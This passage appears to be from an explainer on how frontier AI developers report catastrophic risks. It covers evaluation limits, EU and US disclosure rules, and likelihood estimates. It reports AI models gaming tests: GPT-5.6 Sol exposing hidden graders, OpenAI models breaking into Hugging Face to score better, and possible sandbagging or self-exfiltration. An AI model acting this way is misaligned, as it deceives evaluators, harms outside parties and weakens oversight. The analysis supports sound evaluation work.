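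For novel weapons, the attackers are better equipped and the model would act more like a team of expert scientists. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet fill that role. In one trial, PhD-level experts used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus. Their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic considered an average of 1.8 enough to rule out the capability being tested. But on questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, the model scored 0.603, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because nobody knew what score would indicate a danger.

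Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the requests that might help with novel weapons. Much of the same knowledge is used in medical and biological research, and the company doubted whether it could make the risk very low without unacceptably hindering that research. It also admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help from AI would matter most.

Novel weapons received the higher rating because the possible damage is greater, the tests are less informative, and the filters do not cover the whole threat. They received it even though they are harder to make and Anthropic considered it "highly unlikely" that someone would try to make one, succeed, and use it.

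If Anthropic had used a single entry for chemical and biological weapons, readers would not have seen this difference. The more reassuring rating would have hidden the uncertainty about novel weapons, and the less reassuring one might have led readers to think the filters were failing. The two entries also call for different action, because a new universal jailbreak would immediately weaken the conclusion about known weapons, while the conclusion about novel weapons depends more on whether the next model gives experts better ideas.

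### Threats without an entry

The most obvious gap in Anthropic's February report is the lack of a chapter on cyberattacks. The sabotage chapter considers a model that plants security weaknesses in its developer's code, and the chapter on automated research mentions cyberwarfare as a field that AI might accelerate, but neither assesses the risk of a criminal group using Claude to shut down a hospital.

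Anthropic explains its short list in an appendix. It believes that focusing on a few threats will produce better safeguards than covering many thinly, and it prioritizes threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging. AI must also clearly increase the danger beyond what existing technology already poses, and the scenario must be plausible in light of history. Threats that arrive without early warning get higher priority, because people cannot learn from small incidents first.

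The appendix gives no specific argument for leaving out cyberattack, but remarks in the weapons chapters suggest one. Anthropic argues that defences are harder to build against biological weapons than against cyberattack, and that AI could help defenders more in cybersecurity. Cyberattacks are also common, so defenders get plenty of warning. The company monitors the use of its models in cyberattacks through separate threat intelligence work. It also notes that the risk report is not meant to satisfy every legal requirement, and that other documents will cover the rest.

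These reasons apply better to ordinary cybercrime than to an attack on a power grid or on many hospitals at once. A hospital may know about a weakness for months before it can safely update its equipment, and better defences elsewhere do not help its patients in the meantime. The EU Code requires signatories always to assess the risk of large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that several companies had already discovered attackers using their models.

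Cyber incidents can also appear under another threat's entry. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August 2026. A hospital's security team would have had to look under misalignment to find them, and that rating would still not have covered human attackers.

Anthropic gave a clearer reason for omitting nuclear and radiological weapons, which it had previously grouped with chemical and biological ones. It argued that knowledge can do more to speed up work on a pathogen or a chemical agent, while someone trying to build a nuclear weapon is held back mainly by access to materials. The company continued to work on nuclear risks with the US Department of Energy. Readers may disagree with this argument, but they have no comparable explanation to assess for the missing cyber entry.

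### Evidence that affects several entries

Dividing a report by threat can make the entries look more independent than they are. Anthropic tests for dangerous knowledge with versions of its models trained to refuse less often, since an ordinary model would decline many of the questions. If such a version *sandbagged*, meaning it deliberately performed badly, its biology scores would be too low and the weapons ratings might understate the risk.

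Anthropic considered sandbagging very unlikely and found no clear sign of it, but also wrote that it is difficult to test for directly in many fields. The discussion is in the sabotage chapter, which someone interested only in biological weapons might not read. A discovery of sandbagging would undermine the weapons entries and the automated research entry at the same time.

Suppose a report's authors are 95% sure of each of its three entries. If errors in the entries were independent, the chance that all three are sound would be 0.95³, or about 86%. If all three depended only on one shared finding, the chance would be 95%, but an error in that finding would make every entry wrong. A reader cannot tell which situation applies without knowing what evidence the entries share.

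The ratings for known weapons and sabotage also both depend on protection against theft. Under known weapons, Anthropic relies on most attackers being unable to steal a model and run it without filters. Under sabotage, it considers a model that copies itself to an outside server, which it notes would give thieves another place to steal from. A single security failure could therefore affect both ratings. Anthropic put its account of model security in an appendix to avoid repetition. It would help if each appendix also listed the entries that depend on it.

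### Pathways that nobody listed

Even a threat with its own entry may happen in an unexpected way. For sabotage, Anthropic analysed eight pathways by which a model's actions could lead towards a catastrophe. They include deliberately doing safety research badly, leaving hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and influencing decisions inside a government. For each pathway, it considered how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult its actions would be, and what would probably stop it.

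In the report, Anthropic claimed that the eight pathways, together with others that the same safeguards would stop, account for the vast majority of the risk. It did not claim that the list is complete, and wrote that nobody understands the range of such risks deeply. This argument is sensible because one strong safeguard can block many pathways that its designers never imagined, but it fails if an unlisted pathway avoids the safeguards that the listed ones share.

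The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how that might happen. OpenAI's models attacked the outside company to do better on a test. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it does not closely fit any of Anthropic's eight pathways. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the absence of consistent dangerous goals, but a model can cheat on a test without a lasting hidden goal.

Because its list of four named risks may be incomplete, the EU Code requires companies to search separately for others under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Companies must consider incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. Their tests must include some open-ended exploration, so that evaluators might find behaviour they were not looking for. These requirements do not guarantee a complete list, but they give a regulator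 grounds to ask how a company searched.

### What a European Model Report must contain

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers were to begin a year later, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that signs the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* for each model, normally before the model goes on the market.

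The company must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for every systemic risk it identifies. Samwald and colleagues leave the format open. The company may give a single score such as "moderate", even though this does not separate probability from severity. It may also give a pair of judgements, such as an unlikely event with a high impact, or numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros.

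The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when evaluators have drawn out the model's full capability. The gap would probably be large for Anthropic's known-weapons category, because that rating depends heavily on filters, and probably small for novel weapons.

The Code requires companies to explain their uncertainties and their assumptions about how people will use the model, but it does not require a separate confidence rating. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, companies must also include a *safety margin*, an allowance for error. The margin must account for tests that failed to bring out a model's best performance, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and safeguards that someone might disable or evade.

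Other requirements cover the parts of an entry that developers often leave vague. A company must describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for proceeding, and update the report if one occurs. It must supply all test results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models on the market, it must generally update the report at least every six months. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the safety chapter's minimum standard to be far beyond existing industry practice.

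However, estimates of probability and severity need not determine whether a model goes on sale. For the four named risks, companies must set tiers based on what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. A company could therefore base its decision mainly on a capability threshold, as long as it explained why that threshold kept the risk acceptable.

The public may see much less than the AI Office does. The Office receives the full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Companies must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results, but this could be one sentence per threat, with no probabilities.

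### What American states require developers to publish

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and the law has applied since 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that it requires public disclosure, while comparable European duties involve disclosure to regulators. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons, loss of control, and certain crimes that AI commits autonomously, such as cyberattacks.

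All developers of frontier models must publish basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.law, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part and publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and respond when a model reaches them.

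California doesn't require companies to estimate probability and severity for each risk, as the EU does. Developers can publish the required summaries within a system card, and ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that they may redact trade secrets and information that could harm public safety or security. A system card with separate entries and clear estimates would comply, but so might one that briefly describes the assessment and reports that the model did not reach a threshold.

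For models used inside a company, large developers instead send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence according to CalMatters. Outside researchers may therefore never see these assessments unless a company publishes them, as Anthropic did in February. This matters most for sabotage, because Anthropic expects much of that risk to come from its internal use of its models.

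New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties it shares with California's law, including publishing frameworks, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting serious safety incidents. In 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's definitions and structure as close to those of California's law and New York's amended one.

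Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which neither California nor New York does, according to Wilson Sonsini. This could make entries easier to compare, because a researcher could collect every company's summaries automatically. She would still have to check whether companies mean the same thing by a heading or a rating, because the format does not define those terms.

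McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm wrote before the governor signed the bill, gave 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date, with transparency reports and independent audits starting a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the later date for audits and adds that companies that only then qualify as large developers have 90 days from that point.

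A company that operates in both Europe and the United States can prepare much of this material once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft for an imaginary developer that draws mainly on the EU Code and also on California's law. The level of detail could still differ, since the same analysis might go to regulators in Brussels with probabilities and samples of test answers but appear as a paragraph in a Californian system card. The Illinois audits will not necessarily reveal what that paragraph omits. Auditors must check whether a developer has met its legal obligations and has adequate internal controls, and a developer can pass both checks even if its risk rating is wrong.

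## What a test result shows about a capability

The accuracy of a risk rating depends partly on what the test results behind it can show. A score describes how one model performed on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. Evaluators need several more steps to get from that score to a claim such as "this model could not help a criminal group shut down a hospital", and any of them can go wrong.

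### From threat model to threshold

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that planning a test should begin with the decision it has to inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure they work for, such as a power station. These insiders already know the systems and how to program, so the official would learn very little from a test of general programming. The insiders would need more help moving between computers inside the network, so evaluators should test the model's ability to do this. One possible threshold is that the model can write malicious code and spread it through the network with a good chance of evading standard security products.

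Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute about what the threshold means does more damage once the results are in. They also recommend tasks both at the threshold and within a certain margin of it, so that evaluators can see a model approaching it.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a post from the same security company under its newer name, describes a way to reduce many scores to one capability level. Evaluators sort the tasks by difficulty, run each several times, and find the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a cut-off chosen in advance, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks at level 1, 70% at level 2, 25% at level 3 and 6% at level 4. It reaches level 3 with a 10% cut-off but only level 2 with a 50% cut-off. The lower cut-off makes more sense for attacks on hospitals,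 because a criminal who fails can usually try again.

### Rule-in and rule-out thresholds

A *rule-in threshold* is a score high enough for evaluators to conclude with confidence that a model has a dangerous capability. A *rule-out threshold* is a score low enough for them to conclude that it does not.

Many tests can show either that a model has a capability or that it lacks it, but not both. A model that cannot find an obvious flaw in ten lines of code is unlikely to take over a hospital's network, but many models that can find the flaw would still fail to do so. This easy test can therefore rule out the capability but not establish it. Success in a full attack on a realistic copy of the network would be strong evidence of the capability, while failure might be due to a single awkward step.

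*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the biological example of a multiple-choice test on fixing failed laboratory procedures, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because picking an answer from a list is much easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, so evaluators would need to test further.

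This is why Anthropic could draw a firmer conclusion in February from its virus-planning trial, which had a rule-out threshold, than from its questions on creative biology, which had no threshold of either kind.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but failure shows only that it did not succeed with the tools, time and instructions evaluators gave it. Test results therefore give a lower bound on the model's ability.

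*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that no amount of capability testing can establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have brought out its best performance. Its main example is a 2024 test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. The model initially succeeded on 5% of them. When another team gave the same model better tools and working procedures, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

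A model can also fail a test because it lacks a different skill from the one that interests the reader. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a network that includes industrial control equipment. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

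Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the problem into a formal model. They place danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of a model's true level. They also assume that tests above the true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If *r* is the sensitivity of the tests at each level, *y* is the model's true level and *y\** is the threshold, the chance of missing a model that has crossed the threshold is

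exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y\** to *y*.

Suppose the sensitivity is 1 at every level. A model one level above the threshold then has an exp(−1), or 37%, chance of going undetected, and a model three levels above has a 5% chance. Tripling the sensitivity of the tests would also reduce the chance to 5% at one level above. If evaluators have few good tests near the threshold, they will probably notice late that a model has crossed it. Bova and colleagues accept that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate, and danger does not really fit on one scale, so their mathematical model is more useful for deciding where to add tests than for calculating the risk of a miss.

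### When a negative result is informative

A developer can conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous only if negative results count as evidence. The usual argument for counting them is that evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could, and then leave a margin for error, rather than find the model's absolute limit.

Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. For human misuse, a negative result could count as evidence if the evaluators were better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model that does not refuse requests or the chance to train it for the dangerous task. The developer must then stop anyone from stealing the model, because a thief could make the same changes. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations were still missing important routes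 to harm or failing to bring out models' full abilities.

Outside evaluators now get some of these advantages. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an OpenAI model for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming.

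A result's margin of error matters as much as the effort put into the test. In late 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors for two threats, automated AI research and models that copy themselves and operate independently. A reader can check whether that judgement would still hold at 350 minutes. METR also based the judgement on finding no change in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools that would affect the risk.

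The reply is convincing for amateur attackers, who are unlikely to get more from a model than a specialist team with privileged access. It is weaker for a state with its own experts, and weaker still for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that the testers failed to elicit or might deliberately underperform in the test. The margin must also allow for improvements in tools after the test, and the jump from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows would have exceeded most margins. Developers of models that anyone can download need an especially large margin, because they cannot withdraw the model when someone finds a better way to use it.

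### What the STREAM standard requires

Readers can judge a negative result only if the report describes the effort behind it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria in six groups, for this purpose after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat model that the test concerns; the scores that would rule the capability in or out; an example question and answer |
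| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions; the origin and quality control of the marking scheme; the identity of the markers, human or AI, and checks on their agreement |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the prompting, tools and other methods used to get the best performance |
| Performance | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under different conditions |
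| Baseline | The scores of human participants, with details of their recruitment and expertise; or another comparison, with reasons |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion; the findings that would have overturned it; predictions for the near future; the time available to study the results before release; any notable disagreements |

A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion. On rule-in and rule-out thresholds, for example, it earns half credit for stating whether a score could be strong evidence either way. Full credit also requires the actual score ranges, the reasoning behind them, and a statement of whether the developer set them before or after the test. Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if they show them to an independent body and that body confirms in the report that it saw them.

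STREAM's first version covers only question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It grades the reporting, not the test itself, so a developer could score well by thoroughly describing a poor test, although readers would then have enough information to see that the test was poor.

### How the 2025 reports compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, then settled their differences with the third author, and the companies could object. McCaslin and Righetti had also helped write STREAM, so the study is not an independent test of it.

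The best-documented test in the o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best-documented tests in the Claude 4 and Gemini reports met 11 of 23 and 5 of 19, respectively. Reporting also varied within the o3 report, where another test met only 8 of 22.

The companies often omitted different information. For a test of virology troubleshooting, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores without the intervals. Without expert scores, readers of the Gemini report could see that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models, but not whether it performed well. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison understates the experts'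 ability because they answered a harder version of the test.

Of the 23 criteria in the combined comparison, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any. None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described its elicitation methods, or said which specific findings would have overturned its conclusion. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

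The evidence on progress is patchy because nobody appears to have repeated this comparison for reports published in 2026. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed details in an Anthropic system card, including rule-in and rule-out thresholds, human baselines and versions of the model that do not refuse requests. But the institute found in its 2026 index that company safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

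Even with a more detailed report, readers may not be able to tell whether a model is more dangerous than last year's. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its new safety scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its datasets, graders and policies change.

### Three successes in ten

Even good reporting can leave a lot of uncertainty, as AISI's other simulated attack, "The Last Ones", shows. It has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The April checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

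An increase from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 does not establish that the true success rate doubled. If the attempts are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true success rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. If both checkpoints were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded overall, a gap of at least three successes in either direction would appear about 37% of the time.

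The newer checkpoint may still have been better. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this supports AISI's conclusion that it was stronger. If each checkpoint had made 100 attempts with the same success rates, the intervals would be about 21–40% and 50–70%, which would show a clear improvement even without the Cooling Tower result. Running that many attempts would be expensive, because AISI lets the model process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) in each one.

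Small samples also weaken negative results. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. That rate would be alarming in a tool that criminals could run a hundred times.

One success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack. AISI therefore concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. More attempts in the same simulation would narrow the confidence interval but would not answer that question.

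### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Trials with human participants come closer to measuring uplift directly, but they can be just as hard to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cited, which tested whether AI models helped beginners with the techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models whose safety filters were off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no protocols or technical help, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

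The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

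The interval is wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were signs that AI helped with smaller steps. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to grow the cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers then combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. This analysis uses more of the data, but it deserves less weight than a pre-planned one because the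 researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

The modelled interval suggests that an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely for similar beginners doing similar tasks with the same models, but a doubling remains possible. The interval also describes an average, and a weapons project might need only one unusually capable person. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a single project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

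The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra use alone may not have helped much.

The trial used mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only from August. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A year later, SecureBio found GPT-5.6 Sol highly capable on all its biology benchmarks, but the mid-2025 models had also scored well on benchmarks, and beginners still struggled to use them in the lab. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt that a high score means a large uplift for newer models, but it doesn't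 measure how much uplift those models provide.

### One model, three results

What evaluators count as a success can also change a result a great deal. METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

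| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants working software, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a short cut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success may overstate that ability, because the model has not done the work that made the task long. The cheating can still be relevant to a different threat, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test system is a hacking skill, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

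Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The choice also changes the model's rank. The Decoder notes that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol was either somewhat behind it or far ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest figure to the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

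METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the headline measurement contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change METR's findings. A report that gave only the figure of "11.3 hours" would have left out the uncertainty and the basis for the judgement.

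### When a test becomes too easy

According to The Decoder, METR's test suite also had few tasks that could measure the strongest models, since only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer. A test is *saturated* when models succeed at nearly everything in it, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks was close to that point by May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview completed the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this low limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

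AISI includes the test conditions in the claim. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. Without those conditions, a reader could easily mistake the 16 minutes for the model's limit.

Saturation can also hide progress. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. When SecureBio, which developed the test, required the models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have become saturated, and that OpenAI should have told readers how its version differed.

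Rule-out thresholds become less useful as models improve. For years evaluators could reasonably argue that a model that knew less than a human expert lacked expert-level ability. AISI now reports that models outperform people with PhDs on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting in chemistry and biology. Outperforming experts on these tests doesn't prove that a model can help someone make a weapon, but developers can no longer use the expert score to rule that out. Harder tests and human trials can provide some of the missing evidence, but they take time. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after companies had released newer models.

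### Results with and without safeguards

A low score may mean that a model lacks a dangerous skill, or that it has the skill but refuses to use it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that, to tell these apart, developers should test both a version that does not refuse requests and the version with safeguards, and publish both results.

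| | With safeguards, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | May be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
| **Dangerous capability found without safeguards** | May be safe as a restricted online service, if the safeguards hold and nobody steals the model | Not ready for release in any form |

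Suppose a developer reports only that its model, with safeguards, gave useful help with 1% of requests to attack a hospital. Without safeguards, the model might have helped with 2%, in which case it is bad at the task and a failure of the filters would change little, or with 80%, in which case the filters provide almost all of the hospital's protection. Anthropic's contractors used a model while its bioweapon filters were off, and a test of the protected version would not have shown what that model could do.

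Testing a model with its safeguards on gives only a lower bound on the help an attacker could get, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Testing it without them gives a rough idea of how much more help an attacker could get if they failed, although this result too depends on how well the evaluators brought out the model's abilities.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that few developers reported results both with and without safeguards. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, but had not reported how the versions with safeguards performed. OpenAI had compared both for o1. In 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model and a version without its usual guardrails, so at least one outside evaluator had the access needed to make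 the comparison.

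## Estimating how likely harm is

A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a copy of a hospital's network. The probability that criminals use it to shut down a real hospital also depends on how many of them try, how often they try, how many use the model, how much it helps them, and how well the safeguards work. Evaluators measure only some of these quantities, so a developer that publishes a likelihood has to estimate the rest from incident records or expert judgement, or make assumptions about them.

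### From a capability to a probability

Any estimate of likelihood needs a stated event, period and set of conditions. "A 5% risk of cyberattack" could refer to one hospital this month or to a national emergency within ten years. A more useful statement would be "a 5% chance that criminals using this model will shut down patient care at one or more of the country's hospitals for at least a day during 2027, assuming that the filters stay on and nobody steals the model". Readers can later check whether the event happened, and they know to discard the estimate if either assumption turns out to be false.

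The estimate then needs a value for each link between the capability and the event.

| Quantity | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year without the model | Incident records | Victims may keep quiet, and failed attempts often leave no record |
| New attempts that the model encourages | Threat intelligence, expert judgement | Nobody can count newcomers before they act |
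| Share of attempts that use the model | The developer's usage logs | Attackers disguise their purpose, and logs miss stolen copies |
| Success rate without the model | Past attacks, control groups in trials | Attacks without any AI are becoming rarer |
| Success rate with the model | Capability tests, trials with people | Tests often leave out defenders and other obstacles |
| Effect of safeguards | Attempts by testers to get around them | Attackers may find a method that the testers missed |

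*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes how poor some of this evidence is even for cyberattacks, where records are comparatively good. Public lists of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether an attack involved AI. As criminals adopt AI in less obvious ways, it will also become harder to find out how often they would have succeeded without it. Researchers may then have to recruit people for trials to get a baseline.

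### A year of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In an invented example, criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to lock the systems of one country's hospitals, and 2% succeed without AI, or four a year. The criminals then use a new model in 60 of the 200 attempts, and 3% of those succeed. The expected number of successes rises from four to 4.6 a year (140 × 0.02 + 60 × 0.03).

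Criminals who use the model would expect 1.8 successes, but 1.2 of those would have happened anyway, so the model is responsible for the extra 0.6. An incident database that counted every successful attack involving the model would overstate the model's effect threefold.

The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent and fairly rare events occur, converts an expected number of events into a probability. If the expected number is *m*, the chance of at least one event is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. With 0.6 extra successes expected per year, the chance of at least one is about 45% over a year. If nothing else changed, it would be about 5% over a month and about 95% over five years.

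Now suppose that the evaluators are unsure about the 3%. Their tests are compatible with any success rate from 2%, which would mean no improvement, to 6%. The expected number of extra successes then lies between 0 and 2.4, and the chance of at least one lies between 0 and about 91%. Even though the example assumes exact values for everything else, uncertainty about this one rate makes a single number nearly useless. If every rate from 2% to 6% were equally plausible, a developer could average over the range and report a 62% chance, but someone who saw only that figure wouldn't know how uncertain the evaluators were.

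Other assumptions matter as much. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the original example alone.

| Change to the example | Extra successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 45% |
| Filters make the model useless in 40 of the 60 attempts | 0.2 | 18% |
| The model also attracts 50 new attempts, 3% of which succeed | 2.1 | 88% |
| The model raises success to 6% | 2.4 | 91% |

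The third row shows why testing only success rates can mislead. If newcomers who previously couldn't have attacked a hospital make 50 attempts, they add more to the total than existing criminals add by improving.

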